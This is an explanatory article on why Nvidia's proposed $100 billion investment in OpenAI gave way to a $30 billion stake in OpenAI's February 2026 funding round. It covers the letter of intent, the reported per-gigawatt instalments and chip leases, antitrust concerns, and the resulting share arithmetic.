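# Nvidia's $100 billion OpenAI investment: why Jensen Huang said in March 2026 that it would probably not happen, and what replaced it

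## What Huang said on 4 March 2026

On 4 March 2026 Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the American chip company Nvidia, said that Nvidia would invest $30 billion in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The two companies had announced a plan the previous September under which Nvidia might invest up to $100 billion. Huang said the larger investment was "probably not in the cards" because OpenAI was going to sell its shares to the public. He said Nvidia's $10 billion investment in Anthropic, the OpenAI rival that makes the Claude models, would probably be its last in that company too.

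Huang spoke on stage with Dan Simkowitz, Morgan Stanley's co-president, at the bank's Technology, Media and Telecom Conference in San Francisco. The bank's write-up of the session, *Jensen Huang* (2026), covers his views on computing demand but omits his remarks about investments. The record of those remarks comes from reporters, whose quotations match where they overlap.

On 4 March 2026, Huang said that Nvidia was "going to invest $30 billion in OpenAI", but that a $100 billion investment was "probably not in the cards" because "they're going to go public" (Babu, 2026, for Reuters). *Jensen Huang says a $100 billion investment in OpenAI is 'probably not'* (Lee, 2026) reports that he expected the listing "towards the end of the year". PC Gamer's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang* also quotes him as saying "we finalized our agreement", so by his account the $30 billion was already settled.

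Huang then said that "this might be the last time" Nvidia would get the chance to invest in "a consequential company like this", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Huang Rules Out $100 Billion OpenAI Investment* (2026). He added, "Our $10 billion investment in Anthropic probably will be the last as well."

Nvidia announced that Huang resigned as president, chief executive and board member on 12 November 2026, effective immediately. Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader* that the board named Kress, the chief financial officer, interim chief executive and began searching for a permanent successor.

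### What Nvidia sells, and why the labs need so much of it

Nvidia designs graphics processing units, or GPUs, which are chips that carry out many simple calculations at the same time. Engineers first built them to draw video game graphics, but neural networks need much the same arithmetic. Most buyers today are companies filling data centres. In the quarter that Nvidia reported on 17 November 2026, its data centre business brought in $107.6 billion of a total $115.84 billion, or about 93%, according to *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026).

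OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier labs, companies that build the most capable AI models. They need computing capacity, or "compute", both to train models and to run them. Training a model means adjusting billions of internal numbers over weeks or months on many thousands of chips. Every answer the trained model gives a user then requires more calculation, called inference. Brad Gerstner, an investor who interviewed Huang on a podcast in September 2025, put inference at over 40% of Nvidia's revenue, according to a transcript published by The Singju Post.

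Agents, models that plan and carry out long tasks by themselves, also increase the demand for computing power. Morgan Stanley reported that Huang told the San Francisco audience that agentic AI can use a million times as many tokens as an ordinary prompt. (Tokens are the small units of text or other data that a model reads and writes.) The figure comes from a chip seller and presumably describes an extreme case, but even a tiny fraction of that increase would require a lot of chips.

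The industry measures AI data centres in gigawatts of electrical power, because power limits how much computing a site can do. One gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Some contracts use the "IT-gigawatt", which counts only the power that reaches the computers and excludes cooling and other overheads. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing*, Huang said a one-gigawatt "factory", his word for an AI data centre, probably costs $50 billion to $60 billion. At that price, the September 2025 plan for at least 10 gigawatts would cost $500 billion or more, and Nvidia's full $100 billion would have covered at most a fifth of it.

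### Buying shares in a customer

When Huang spoke, OpenAI was a private company, with no shares on any stock exchange. Private companies raise money in funding rounds, in which they sell new shares to chosen investors at an agreed price based on the company's valuation. If a company and its investors agree that it is worth $90 billion before the investment (the pre-money valuation) and the investors put in $10 billion, the company is then worth $100 billion on paper (the post-money valuation), and the new investors own a tenth of it.

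An initial public offering, or IPO, is a company's first sale of shares to the public, after which anyone can buy them on an exchange. Reuters had reported in 2025 that OpenAI was preparing for an IPO that could value it at up to $1 trillion, as Babu noted in a fuller account of the talk.

The $100 billion plan was at an earlier stage than either of these. It rested on a letter of intent, a signed but usually non-binding statement of what two parties plan to agree. The companies had still not completed the deal in December 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported a warning in Nvidia's latest quarterly filing that there was "no assurance" the company would complete its planned investments in OpenAI, Anthropic or the chipmaker Intel. On 1 February 2026, Huang told reporters in Taipei that the $100 billion was "never a commitment" and that Nvidia would consider funding rounds "one at a time" (Bloomberg,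 *OpenAI Investment Wasn’t ‘a Commitment,’ Nvidia’s Huang Says*, 2026).

A chip company may want to own part of a customer because a fast-growing lab often wants more chips than its present income will pay for. A supplier with spare cash can cover some of the shortfall, make sales it would otherwise have made later or lost to a competitor, and hold a stake that gains value if the customer does well. Nvidia has the cash, since $30 billion is a little over three weeks' revenue at the rate of sales it reported in November 2026.

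If a lab gets into trouble, Nvidia risks losing the lab's chip orders at about the same time as its shares in the lab lose their value. Some analysts had also called the arrangement circular, Babu reported, because the labs were likely to spend Nvidia's investment on Nvidia's processors.

### The hedges, and what the headlines did to them

Huang hedged everything he said about Nvidia's investments except the $30 billion. He said that the $100 billion investment would "probably" not happen, that this "might be" Nvidia's last chance to invest in OpenAI, and that Nvidia would "probably" stop investing in Anthropic.

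The phrase "a consequential company like this" is also ambiguous. It may mean OpenAI alone, or any company of that importance that is still private. On the broader reading, Huang was saying that the chance to invest in such companies before they go public was ending, and Anthropic was his second example. Babu took the narrow meaning and wrote that these might be Nvidia's last investments "in those companies". That reading is safer because it relies only on the two companies Huang named.

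The reason Huang gave was also about OpenAI. In the published quotations, he includes Anthropic only with the words "as well" and gives no separate explanation. Lee noted that OpenAI had not publicly said it planned to list, and Anthropic had said it had not made a final decision. Huang was therefore giving a rough date for a share sale that OpenAI had not announced. He was presumably well informed, since Nvidia had just agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI, but he was still forecasting a customer's plans.

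News coverage dropped much of this caution. Bloomberg quoted the "probably" accurately, but under a headline in which Huang "Rules Out" the investment. The Canadian broadcaster BNN Bloomberg published the Reuters story at a web address containing the words "will not be able to invest". Newsquawk (2026), a service that sends one-line alerts to traders, reported that the $100 billion was "not in the cards", though it kept the "probably" for Anthropic. Temple (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, wrote that he "just drew a line in the sand". Suresh (2026), in *Nvidia’s Huang Says $30B OpenAI Investment May Be Last Pre-IPO Deal*, was more careful about the hedge but described the sum as an "additional" $100 billion, as if it would have come on top of the $30 billion, when it was the maximum for the whole earlier plan.

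Leaving out "probably" makes little difference to the $100 billion, because investors are right to plan on something not happening when the chief executive of a listed company tells them it probably won't. The Financial Times had also reported in February that the two companies had abandoned the deal. Overstating the original commitment seems a worse distortion. Bloomberg described the $100 billion as a maximum that Nvidia "had once pledged", and Babu called it a deal. Presenting the episode as a firm promise followed by a firm refusal makes it look like a broken commitment. The documents and quotations support a less dramatic account, in which an upper limit in a letter of intent gave way to a smaller sum that the parties had actually agreed.

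Huang hedged the word "last", and he did not announce an end to Nvidia's investing in general. Later that month Kress, then still finance chief, listed "ecosystem investments", meaning stakes in companies that build on or buy Nvidia's products, among the company's near-term uses of cash, according to MarketBeat. In February Huang had also told CNBC's *Mad Money* that he would welcome the chance to invest in an OpenAI IPO, Lee reported. That is a little hard to reconcile with the reason he gave in March.

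### More compute, by way of the cloud companies

In the same talk, Huang described a large increase in what Nvidia would supply to OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of this supply is indirect. As IEEE ComSoc noted, both labs use Nvidia's chips through cloud providers. A cloud provider buys the chips from Nvidia, installs them in its data centres and rents the capacity to the lab for as long as the lab uses it.

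OpenAI had long relied on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Huang said that Nvidia had helped OpenAI add capacity on Oracle's cloud, OCI, and Amazon's, AWS. According to Suresh's account, he said "We're ramping AWS like mad" to give OpenAI still more capacity. The aim for Anthropic was to expand "aggressively" at both AWS and Azure.

He added a third customer, Meta's new Superintelligence Labs, which he said needed "a few million GPUs" on top of what Meta already required. According to Newsquawk, he called these "three new growth vectors" and said that demand had gone from "incredibly high" to higher than that. Two of the three were the labs in which he had just said Nvidia would probably not invest further. He did not present the smaller stake in OpenAI as a retreat from it as a customer.

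Straight after giving the IPO as his reason, Huang said he was "fairly sure" that if Nvidia provided the compute OpenAI needed, "the revenues will more than follow". He did not say whose revenues he meant, but the rest of the talk suggests OpenAI's. His theme that day was that "compute equals revenues" for any company that uses AI, because more computing produces more tokens and customers pay for tokens. He could also have meant Nvidia's revenues, since more capacity means more chips sold. If he meant OpenAI's, he was telling investors that OpenAI would soon earn enough from its own customers to pay for its computing and would have less need of Nvidia's capital.

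## How the $100 billion was meant to be paid

On 22 September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced that they had signed a letter of intent for the plan that Huang set aside in March 2026. Each company published the joint announcement in nearly identical words (Nvidia, 2025; OpenAI, 2025), but neither published the letter with it. Most of the detail therefore comes from Nvidia's later filings and from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

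### The announced terms

OpenAI was to deploy "at least 10 gigawatts" of Nvidia systems, which meant millions of GPUs. Nvidia intended to put as much as $100 billion into OpenAI, paying "progressively as each gigawatt is deployed". The first gigawatt was to start up in the second half of 2026 on Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips.

The announcement said OpenAI would install at least ten gigawatts and Nvidia would pay up to $100 billion, so its wording allowed Nvidia to pay well under $100 billion for all ten gigawatts.

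In the announcement's summary, the companies wrote that the first gigawatt "will be deployed" in the second half of 2026, but in the main text they wrote less firmly that it was "targeted to come online" then. Nvidia also listed its "intent to invest up to $100 billion" first among its forward-looking statements. These are statements about the future that get some protection under US securities law if the company warns investors that they may not come true.

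OpenAI called Nvidia a "preferred" partner for computing and networking. OpenAI executives told CNBC that they would also keep working with other chipmakers and the large cloud companies, according to a report that Newsio (2025) republished.

CNBC's account of the talks may explain why the announcement gave so few details. Huang and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, negotiated largely by themselves, without bankers, in video calls and one-to-one meetings. They finished hours before Altman flew to Texas to present OpenAI's other data centre plans. OpenAI told Microsoft, its principal shareholder, only a day before the signing. Nvidia and OpenAI said they would settle the details "in the coming weeks".

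### One instalment, step by step

Spread over ten gigawatts, $100 billion comes to an average of $10 billion per gigawatt. CNBC's sources said that Nvidia would pay in ten instalments, or tranches, of exactly that size. Together with Reuters' *Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI* (2025), their account gives this sequence:

1. OpenAI and Nvidia sign a definitive agreement, the binding contract under which OpenAI will acquire Nvidia's systems.
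2. Within about a month, Nvidia pays OpenAI $10 billion in cash and receives new shares at a price that values the whole company at $500 billion.
3. OpenAI and its partners find a site, power and the rest of the money, then build a data centre and install the systems.
4. As the new capacity comes online, Nvidia pays another $10 billion, for shares priced at OpenAI's valuation at that time.
5. The companies repeat steps 3 and 4 until Nvidia has made nine of these later payments.

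The Financial Times differed on step 2, reporting that Nvidia would pay the first $10 billion only when OpenAI had deployed the first gigawatt, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia to Invest Up to $100 Billion in OpenAI*. The earlier payment seems more likely, although the Financial Times's version is closer to the announced wording and matches ten payments to ten gigawatts. Reuters and CNBC both reported the earlier payment from people familiar with the deal, and OpenAI had a use for the money before any building opened. Seetharaman and Wang, also of Reuters, wrote that OpenAI planned to use the initial $10 billion to secure more funding.

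The first instalment would have bought about 2% of OpenAI at a valuation of $500 billion. Siegler, a technology writer, noted that the purchase would also support that valuation. Until then, the figure had come from a sale of existing shares, which raised no money for the company.

Nobody could say in advance what the other $90 billion would buy. If OpenAI's share price had never moved, the full $100 billion would have bought about a sixth of the company. If OpenAI's value had doubled to $1 trillion before the second instalment and stayed there, Nvidia would have ended up with about a tenth. (Both figures leave out new shares for other investors and the stake Nvidia already held from a funding round in October 2024.)

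CNBC reported that the aim was to avoid heavy dilution, the fall in existing owners' percentage stakes when a company issues new shares. The arrangement would have worked well for OpenAI as long as its valuation kept rising. Nvidia would have fixed the price at the time of the deal for only a tenth of its money, while early investors usually want to lock in the early price for all of theirs.

A person close to OpenAI told Reuters that the shares would carry no votes, so Nvidia would have shared in OpenAI's gains and losses without being able to vote for its directors.

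The companies did not announce the share price, the type of shares or the size of the instalments. They also never publicly defined "deployed". A gigawatt of chips might count as deployed on delivery, on installation or only once the machines were running, and those dates can be months apart. CNBC's phrase "as new capacity comes online" suggests the last of these, but a contract that tied $10 billion to each gigawatt would have needed an exact test. The companies did not say whether Nvidia could refuse an instalment, or what would happen if OpenAI stopped after two or three gigawatts.

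### Renting the chips

Reuters' source said that OpenAI could use Nvidia's cash to buy Nvidia's chips. A few days later, Gardizy and Muppidi reported in The Information that the companies were discussing a lease (*In OpenAI Megadeal, Nvidia Discusses a New Business Model*). CNBC's sources confirmed that OpenAI planned to lease the chips, according to a CNBC report that Newsio republished as *Nvidia’s investment in OpenAI will be in cash* (2025). The leases would last for the chips' useful life, which one source put at up to five years.

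Huang had estimated that Nvidia's GPUs account for $35 billion of the roughly $50 billion cost of a one-gigawatt data centre. To buy the chips, OpenAI would need that $35 billion at about the time it installed them. Leasing them over five years would instead cost about $7 billion a year, before any financing charge.

One person told Seetharaman and Wang that OpenAI expected to save 10–15% by leasing instead of buying. Spreading payments out usually costs more in total, so the estimate may have included the cost of the capital that OpenAI would otherwise have had to raise.

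Leasing would have moved risk from OpenAI to Nvidia. Nvidia would still have owned the chips, so it would have borne much of the loss if better ones appeared, say, two years later. Seetharaman and Wang noted that uncertainty about how long the chips would last already made them harder to finance than land and buildings. Nvidia would also have depended on OpenAI to keep paying rent while owning shares in it. Nvidia declined to comment to CNBC on the leases, and the reported terms remained plans.

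### What each company stood to gain

The deal would give OpenAI cash for its construction programme and make it easier to borrow the rest. Its executives called selling shares the most expensive way to fund data centres. Shareholders keep a claim on a company's future profits, while a lender's claim ends once the loan is repaid. OpenAI therefore wanted to borrow, but it had no investment-grade credit rating and was spending more cash than it brought in, so lenders would charge it a high rate. Executives told Seetharaman and Wang that Nvidia's backing gave lenders confidence. If so, the first $10 billion would help OpenAI borrow more in addition to providing cash.

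OpenAI also wanted to deal directly with Nvidia instead of renting its chips from cloud companies. Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, said OpenAI "does want to go direct" (Roytburg, 2025, *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal ‘still’ isn’t signed*).

At Huang's figure of $35 billion per gigawatt, Nvidia would sell or lease $350 billion of chips to OpenAI for the ten gigawatts, some of it paid for with Nvidia's own investment. Roytburg cites analysts' estimates of up to $500 billion in revenue for Nvidia. That looks too high, since $500 billion is roughly the full cost of the ten data centres, including the buildings. Huang gave a lower figure that November in Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), putting Nvidia's part at about $30 billion per gigawatt for the Grace Blackwell generation, though he said it was "probably higher" for Rubin.

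Paying in stages also limited what Nvidia could lose. If OpenAI had stalled after two gigawatts, Nvidia would have had perhaps $20 billion or $30 billion in shares at risk, plus any chips it had leased out, and kept the rest of the $100 billion.

Nvidia may also have wanted to keep OpenAI away from a competitor's chips. According to Wccftech's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, the talks stalled in the summer of 2025, and Huang revived the deal after seeing a news story that OpenAI might use Google's AI chips and calling Altman to ask whether it was true. Nvidia responded that it does "not require any of the companies we invest in" to use its technology. That may be accurate as a general policy, but under this letter Nvidia would pay as OpenAI installed Nvidia systems. OpenAI could buy from Google or anyone else, but it would get no money from Nvidia for that capacity.

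On the November call, Huang described the investment as a way to work more closely with OpenAI on technology and to own part of a "once-in-a-generation company". He expected "extraordinary returns". According to CNBC, Nvidia's market value had already risen by $170 billion after the investment was announced, more than the maximum it had said it might invest.

### What the letter left to others

About $40 billion of the cost of each gigawatt had to come from somewhere other than Nvidia's investment. Leasing the chips would have reduced the sum needed at the start, because Nvidia would have supplied $35 billion of them and collected the money over several years. That would have left about $15 billion to pay for land, buildings and standard equipment. A $10 billion instalment from Nvidia would have covered two-thirds of that, but CNBC's sources said OpenAI would spend most of Nvidia's money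 on computing. OpenAI would then have needed other money for the buildings, and in September 2025 it had not yet borrowed any.

The timing of the payments made this harder. After the first instalment, each payment would arrive only when a data centre came online, too late to help build it. OpenAI could put the money towards the next site, but if the first gigawatt came online a year late, the second instalment would also be a year late, probably delaying everything that depended on it.

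OpenAI did not have enough sites ready for ten gigawatts. Its executives told CNBC that they had reviewed 700 to 800 locations since January 2025 and were narrowing the list by available energy, permits and financing. Reuters compared ten gigawatts to the power needs of more than eight million American households, and a utility cannot supply that much at short notice.

Nvidia acknowledged the problem in the quarterly report it filed that November, *Form 10-Q* (2025). It called the expansion of energy capacity a "complex, multi-year process" and warned that customers with less capital might struggle to finance large projects. That passage did not name OpenAI, but elsewhere in the filing Nvidia wrote that the timing and size of its investments, including the one in OpenAI, would depend partly on "the ability of our partners to successfully develop and deploy AI infrastructure".

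It is also unclear which data centres would have counted. Kress said on the November call that Nvidia served OpenAI through Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a neocloud (a smaller cloud company that rents out AI chips). She said this would continue for the foreseeable future, and that Nvidia would help OpenAI add "self-build infrastructure". This suggests that only data centres OpenAI built for itself would have triggered instalments. If so, OpenAI could have rented several more gigawatts of Nvidia chips from cloud companies without receiving any of the $100 billion.

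### Competition concerns

Lawyers soon raised antitrust concerns about the deal because Nvidia had more than half of the market for the GPUs that run AI data centres. Rebecca Haw Allensworth, an antitrust professor at Vanderbilt Law School, told Reuters that the stake would give Nvidia an incentive to refuse chips to OpenAI's rivals or sell to them on worse terms. Andre Barlow, an antitrust lawyer, thought the deal could also hurt Nvidia's own competitors, such as AMD, by tying OpenAI more closely to Nvidia.

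An Nvidia spokesperson responded that the company would make "every customer a top priority, with or without any equity stake". Nvidia would have no voting rights, but it would still profit from OpenAI's success, so Allensworth's concern remains. Nvidia's agreement that November to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic does more to address it, because a supplier with a large stake in each of two rival labs has less reason to favour one of them. Smaller labs without Nvidia's money could still worry.

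American regulators divided oversight of the industry in 2024, with the Department of Justice taking Nvidia and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) taking Microsoft and OpenAI, according to an Associated Press report carried by Cheddar. The week before the announcement, Gail Slater, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said of the industry in general that enforcers "must focus on preventing exclusionary conduct" over the resources AI companies need. Barlow noted that the Trump administration had taken a pro-business approach to regulation, and said the question was whether the agencies would see the investment as helping AI growth or slowing it.

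The campaign group Demand Progress called on the FTC to investigate the deal in its *Media Alert* (2025), published on 28 October. It argued that the companies may have structured the deal to gain the benefits of a merger while avoiding the scrutiny. The group also wrote that Nvidia "will invest $100 billion", treating the maximum in a letter of intent as a settled purchase. Regulators had little to examine then, because Nvidia had not yet bought any shares under the plan.

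In March 2026, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal opened an investigation into Nvidia's $20 billion deal with the chip startup Groq, not its OpenAI investment, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren, Blumenthal Question Whether NVIDIA’s $20 Billion Groq Deal is Attempt to* (2026).

### Whether anyone was bound

A letter of intent usually binds neither side. Companies sign one so that they can announce a plan and start work on it while their lawyers write the contract. Some letters make a few side promises binding, such as keeping the talks confidential, but Nvidia and OpenAI announced none.

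On the day of the announcement in September, Huang called the plan "the biggest AI infrastructure project in history" in a television interview that Nvidia wrote up on its blog. Nvidia said then that it intended to invest, but two months later it wrote in its Form 10-Q only that it had signed "a letter of intent with an opportunity to invest in OpenAI".

In its filing, Nvidia listed $6.5 billion of investment commitments as of 26 October 2025, $5 billion of them for Intel, so the $100 billion for OpenAI was not included. Nvidia described its Anthropic investment as "an agreement, subject to certain closing conditions", but warned that there was "no assurance" it would even sign a definitive agreement with OpenAI.

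Nvidia also wrote that its available cash might limit what it could invest. It held $60.6 billion in cash and marketable securities at the time, too little to pay $100 billion at once. But the plan spread the payments over years, and Nvidia's operations had brought in $66.5 billion of cash in the previous nine months, so a lack of cash was probably not the main obstacle on Nvidia's side.

On 19 November, Kress told analysts that the companies were "working toward a definitive agreement". On 2 December, ten weeks after the companies had promised details "in the coming weeks", someone at a UBS conference in Arizona asked her how much of the ten gigawatts was locked in. "We still haven't completed a definitive agreement," she replied.

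Kress added that Nvidia had left the new OpenAI agreement out of its sales outlook, then roughly $500 billion of Blackwell and Rubin systems for 2025 and 2026. The first gigawatt was nevertheless due within that period. By the end of January 2026, the Wall Street Journal was reporting that the plan had stalled and that Huang had stressed it was nonbinding, according to Fortune (2026).

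## How $100 billion became $30 billion

On 30 January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that talks on the $100 billion plan had stalled. The smaller deal took shape over the next four weeks, and on 27 February OpenAI announced a funding round that included $30 billion from Nvidia. Much of what is known about those weeks comes from anonymous sources, and the rest comes from Huang's answers to reporters, company statements and a few cautiously worded sentences in Nvidia's financial disclosures.

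### The reported stall

In September 2025 OpenAI expected to finish the negotiations within weeks. Four months later they were still in the early stages, according to unnamed sources in The Wall Street Journal's *The $100 Billion Megadeal Between OpenAI and Nvidia Is on Ice*. Some said the two companies were rethinking the partnership. The latest idea was for Nvidia to invest tens of billions of dollars in OpenAI's ongoing funding round.

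The Journal's sources also said that some people inside Nvidia were concerned about the deal. According to Wu (2026), in *Nvidia CEO signals investment in OpenAI round may be largest yet*, the Journal reported that Huang had privately stressed that the deal was nonbinding, criticised a lack of discipline in OpenAI's business approach and expressed concern about competition. Ma (2026), in *Nvidia CEO denies ‘nonsense’ report he’s unhappy with OpenAI*, named the competitors as Anthropic and Google's owner, Alphabet. Nvidia had itself agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic two months earlier.

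Bloomberg's *Nvidia Halts Plan to Invest $100 Billion in OpenAI, WSJ Says* (2026) said the negotiations had "broken down". That was stronger than the Journal's "on ice", and probably too strong, since the Journal reported that the companies were still talking, but about a different kind of investment.

### Huang's answers in Taipei

Huang was in Taipei that weekend, and reporters questioned him on both days. On Saturday 31 January, a reporter asked about the suggestion that he was unhappy with OpenAI. "That's nonsense," he said. He said he loved working with Altman and that Nvidia would "absolutely be involved" in the current round, with "probably the largest investment we've ever made". Asked whether it would be $100 billion, he said, "No, no, nothing like that," according to Ma.

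On Sunday he added that the $100 billion was "never a commitment". *Pledge to invest $100 billion in OpenAI was ‘never a commitment’* (Wu and Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him more fully as saying that OpenAI had "invited us to invest up to $100 billion" and that Nvidia was "very happy and honored" by the invitation. This account understates Nvidia's role, since the company had announced the investment in September as its own intention. It is also hard to reconcile with the earlier report that Huang had revived the talks himself by phoning Altman.

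A reporter then asked whether the first gigawatt was on schedule. "It's up to OpenAI," Huang said. "It's their infrastructure." Under the September plan, most of Nvidia's payments would have depended on when that infrastructure came online.

Huang denied being unhappy with OpenAI, but he agreed that the plan was nonbinding and that Nvidia would invest far less than $100 billion. Other evidence supports most of the rest of the Journal's report. Kress had said in December that there was still no definitive agreement, and within a month of the report Nvidia agreed to invest tens of billions of dollars in the round.

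Of the Journal's claims, only Huang's reported private criticism of OpenAI has no on-the-record support. The Journal's sources were right about what outsiders could later check, which makes them somewhat more believable here too. Even if Huang did privately criticize how OpenAI ran its business, he could still have thought its shares worth buying.

### The chips that OpenAI found too slow

Eight unnamed sources told Reuters that OpenAI was dissatisfied with some of Nvidia's latest chips and had been looking for alternatives since 2025 (*OpenAI is unsatisfied with some Nvidia chips and looking for alternatives*, 2 February 2026).

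The complaint was about inference, which seven of the sources said Nvidia's hardware did too slowly for certain jobs, such as writing software or having an AI system communicate with other programs. A chip spends more of its time fetching data from memory, and less doing arithmetic, during inference than during training. Nvidia's GPUs keep much of that data in separate memory chips, and fetching it from there takes time. Some smaller chip companies instead build large amounts of fast memory, called SRAM, into the processor, which costs more but can produce answers sooner.

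One source said the problem was most visible in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, and that staff blamed some of its weaknesses on Nvidia's hardware. Altman came close to saying the same on the record when he told reporters on a 30 January call that customers using OpenAI's coding models would "put a big premium on speed for coding work", and that a recent deal with the chip startup Cerebras would help provide it. He said casual ChatGPT users needed speed less.

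Nvidia had approached both Cerebras and Groq, another maker of chips with a lot of SRAM, about a possible acquisition, according to Reuters' sources. Cerebras declined and signed with OpenAI. Groq had also been in talks to supply OpenAI, but in December Nvidia agreed to license Groq's technology for $20 billion and hired away its chip designers. One source said this ended OpenAI's talks with Groq. In its statement, Nvidia said only that Groq's technology complemented its own product plans.

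Both companies also replied to the main complaint. Nvidia said customers chose it for inference because it offered "the best performance and total cost of ownership at scale". An OpenAI spokesperson said Nvidia powered the vast majority of OpenAI's inference fleet and gave the best performance per dollar.

Both replies are consistent with what the sources said, because a chip can produce the most answers per dollar and still deliver each one too slowly for a programmer waiting for it. One source also said the new hardware would meet only about 10% of OpenAI's future inference needs. If Nvidia kept the rest, it would still supply the vast majority.

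A need that small seems unlikely to have ended a ten-gigawatt plan by itself, but it may have slowed the talks. One person told Reuters that OpenAI's changing product plans had altered the kind of computing it needed and "bogged down" the negotiations. OpenAI had also signed deals for rival GPUs from AMD and others in the meantime. The Journal's sources had instead attributed the delay to doubts at Nvidia. Both explanations could be right, since a customer that wants several kinds of chip has less reason to commit to ten gigawatts from one supplier.

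### From "tens of billions" to $30 billion

Reports of the sum varied at first. The Decoder's *Nvidia is reportedly investing $20 billion in OpenAI* (2026) gave the figure as $20 billion. By 19 February the Financial Times was reporting that Nvidia was close to a $30 billion investment that would replace the $100 billion plan, according to OODA Loop's *Nvidia and OpenAI abandon unfinished $100bn deal in favour of $30bn investment*.

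Méndez and Hu (2026) report in *Nvidia close to investing US$30 billion in OpenAI’s mega funding round* that a person familiar with the matter confirmed the $30 billion, but they cite only the Financial Times for the claim that it replaced the earlier plan. Their source said that the September agreement had taken much longer than either side expected and that OpenAI would use much of the new capital to buy Nvidia's chips. The money could therefore still return to Nvidia as sales, as it could have under the earlier plan.

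Nvidia had confirmed very little in public when OpenAI announced the investment on 27 February. On 25 February, in Nvidia's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Huang told analysts that the company was still working with OpenAI "toward a partnership agreement" and believed "we are close". Nvidia also disclosed that it was "finalizing an investment and partnership agreement with OpenAI" but could not guarantee completing it, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026).

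### The round of 27 February

OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion. Amazon would invest $50 billion, Nvidia $30 billion and SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, $30 billion. This gives a post-money valuation of $840 billion. The valuation of about $830 billion in earlier news reports was probably the same pre-money figure plus a $100 billion round.

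In the same announcement, OpenAI said it would use five gigawatts of computing capacity on Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems. It did not mention the September letter of intent, and it gave no conditions or payment dates for any of the $110 billion, although the investors' disclosures contain both.

Amazon had firmly agreed to pay only $15 billion at first, on 31 March. Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) describes a separate agreement under which it must buy the other $35 billion of shares when OpenAI meets certain milestones or lists its shares in the United States, whichever comes first. Amazon may choose to pay sooner, but the obligation ends if it has not invested the money by 31 December 2028. In its press release, Amazon made this second investment sound much more certain, writing that the $35 billion would follow "in the coming months when certain conditions are met".

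SoftBank divided its $30 billion into three equal instalments, due on 1 April, 1 July and 1 October 2026. SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) said a public listing might bring the later dates forward. SoftBank set no milestones for OpenAI to meet, only the usual closing conditions. It planned to raise the money at first through bridge loans, short-term loans that a borrower expects to replace with other funds. It borrowed $10 billion on 1 July to pay the second instalment, according to SoftBank's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026).

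Of the $110 billion, $35 billion from Amazon depended on future events and $20 billion from SoftBank was not due until July or later. Together, these made up half the total, not counting anything Nvidia might pay late.

Nvidia paid some of its share later. Its quarterly report shows that it spent $18.6 billion in cash on stakes in private companies and similar holdings in the three months to 26 April 2026. Even if all of that went to OpenAI, $11.4 billion of the $30 billion was still unpaid two months after the announcement. In a note to the report, Nvidia also listed $27 billion of outstanding investment commitments across all companies, "subject to certain contingencies", which it expected to pay by the end of its financial year in January 2027. The note did not break the total down by company or explain the contingencies.

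News reports of the round were less exact about this. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026), published on 1 April, reported that Nvidia and SoftBank had "each put in $30 billion", though SoftBank was only paying its first $10 billion that day.

By the time the round closed on 31 March, other investors had added $12 billion. OpenAI (2026) reported "$122 billion in committed capital" and a post-money valuation of $852 billion, so they had paid the same price as the round's earlier investors. They included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX and several large fund managers. Microsoft, an existing shareholder, also took part, and individuals put in more than $3 billion through banks. Much of the committed money had yet to arrive.

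### What the $30 billion bought

On the figures OpenAI announced in February, dividing Nvidia's $30 billion by the post-money valuation gives its new stake:

30 ÷ (730 + 110) = 30 ÷ 840 ≈ 3.6%

The extra $12 billion at closing reduced Nvidia's new stake slightly, to 3.5%. Both figures assume that every investor pays in full. If Amazon's $35 billion never arrived, OpenAI would issue fewer shares and Nvidia would own closer to 3.7%. These figures exclude the stake Nvidia already held from October 2024.

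Suppose instead that Nvidia had invested the full $100 billion at the February price, with Amazon and SoftBank still investing $80 billion between them. The round would then have come to $180 billion:

100 ÷ (730 + 180) = 100 ÷ 910 ≈ 11%

Nvidia would have invested a little over three times as much money for about three times the stake. The stake would have grown slightly less than the investment because the extra $70 billion would also have raised OpenAI's valuation. This comparison is hypothetical, since nobody proposed that Nvidia pay $100 billion at once.

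Because of the delay, Nvidia missed a lower price on the first instalment. In the autumn of 2025, $10 billion was to buy 2% of OpenAI, which the February round would have diluted to about 1.7%. At the February price, $10 billion bought about 1.2%.

SoftBank's larger holding also shows the value of investing early. It expected to own about 13% of OpenAI after investing a total of $64.6 billion. Its latest $30 billion bought 3.6%, the same share as Nvidia's $30 billion, so the $34.6 billion it had already invested since September 2024 must account for roughly 9%.

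### Instalments per gigawatt, or shares in a round

| | September 2025 plan | February 2026 round |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's maximum investment | $100 billion | $30 billion |
| Status | Letter of intent, with no definitive agreement | Final agreement, by Huang's account |
| When Nvidia would pay | Reportedly $10 billion on signing, then $10 billion as each gigawatt came online | Partly after April 2026, with no announced link to gigawatts |
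| Price of the shares | Reportedly a $500 billion valuation at first, then OpenAI's valuation at each payment | $730 billion pre-money |
| Nvidia's new stake | Impossible to know in advance | About 3.6% |

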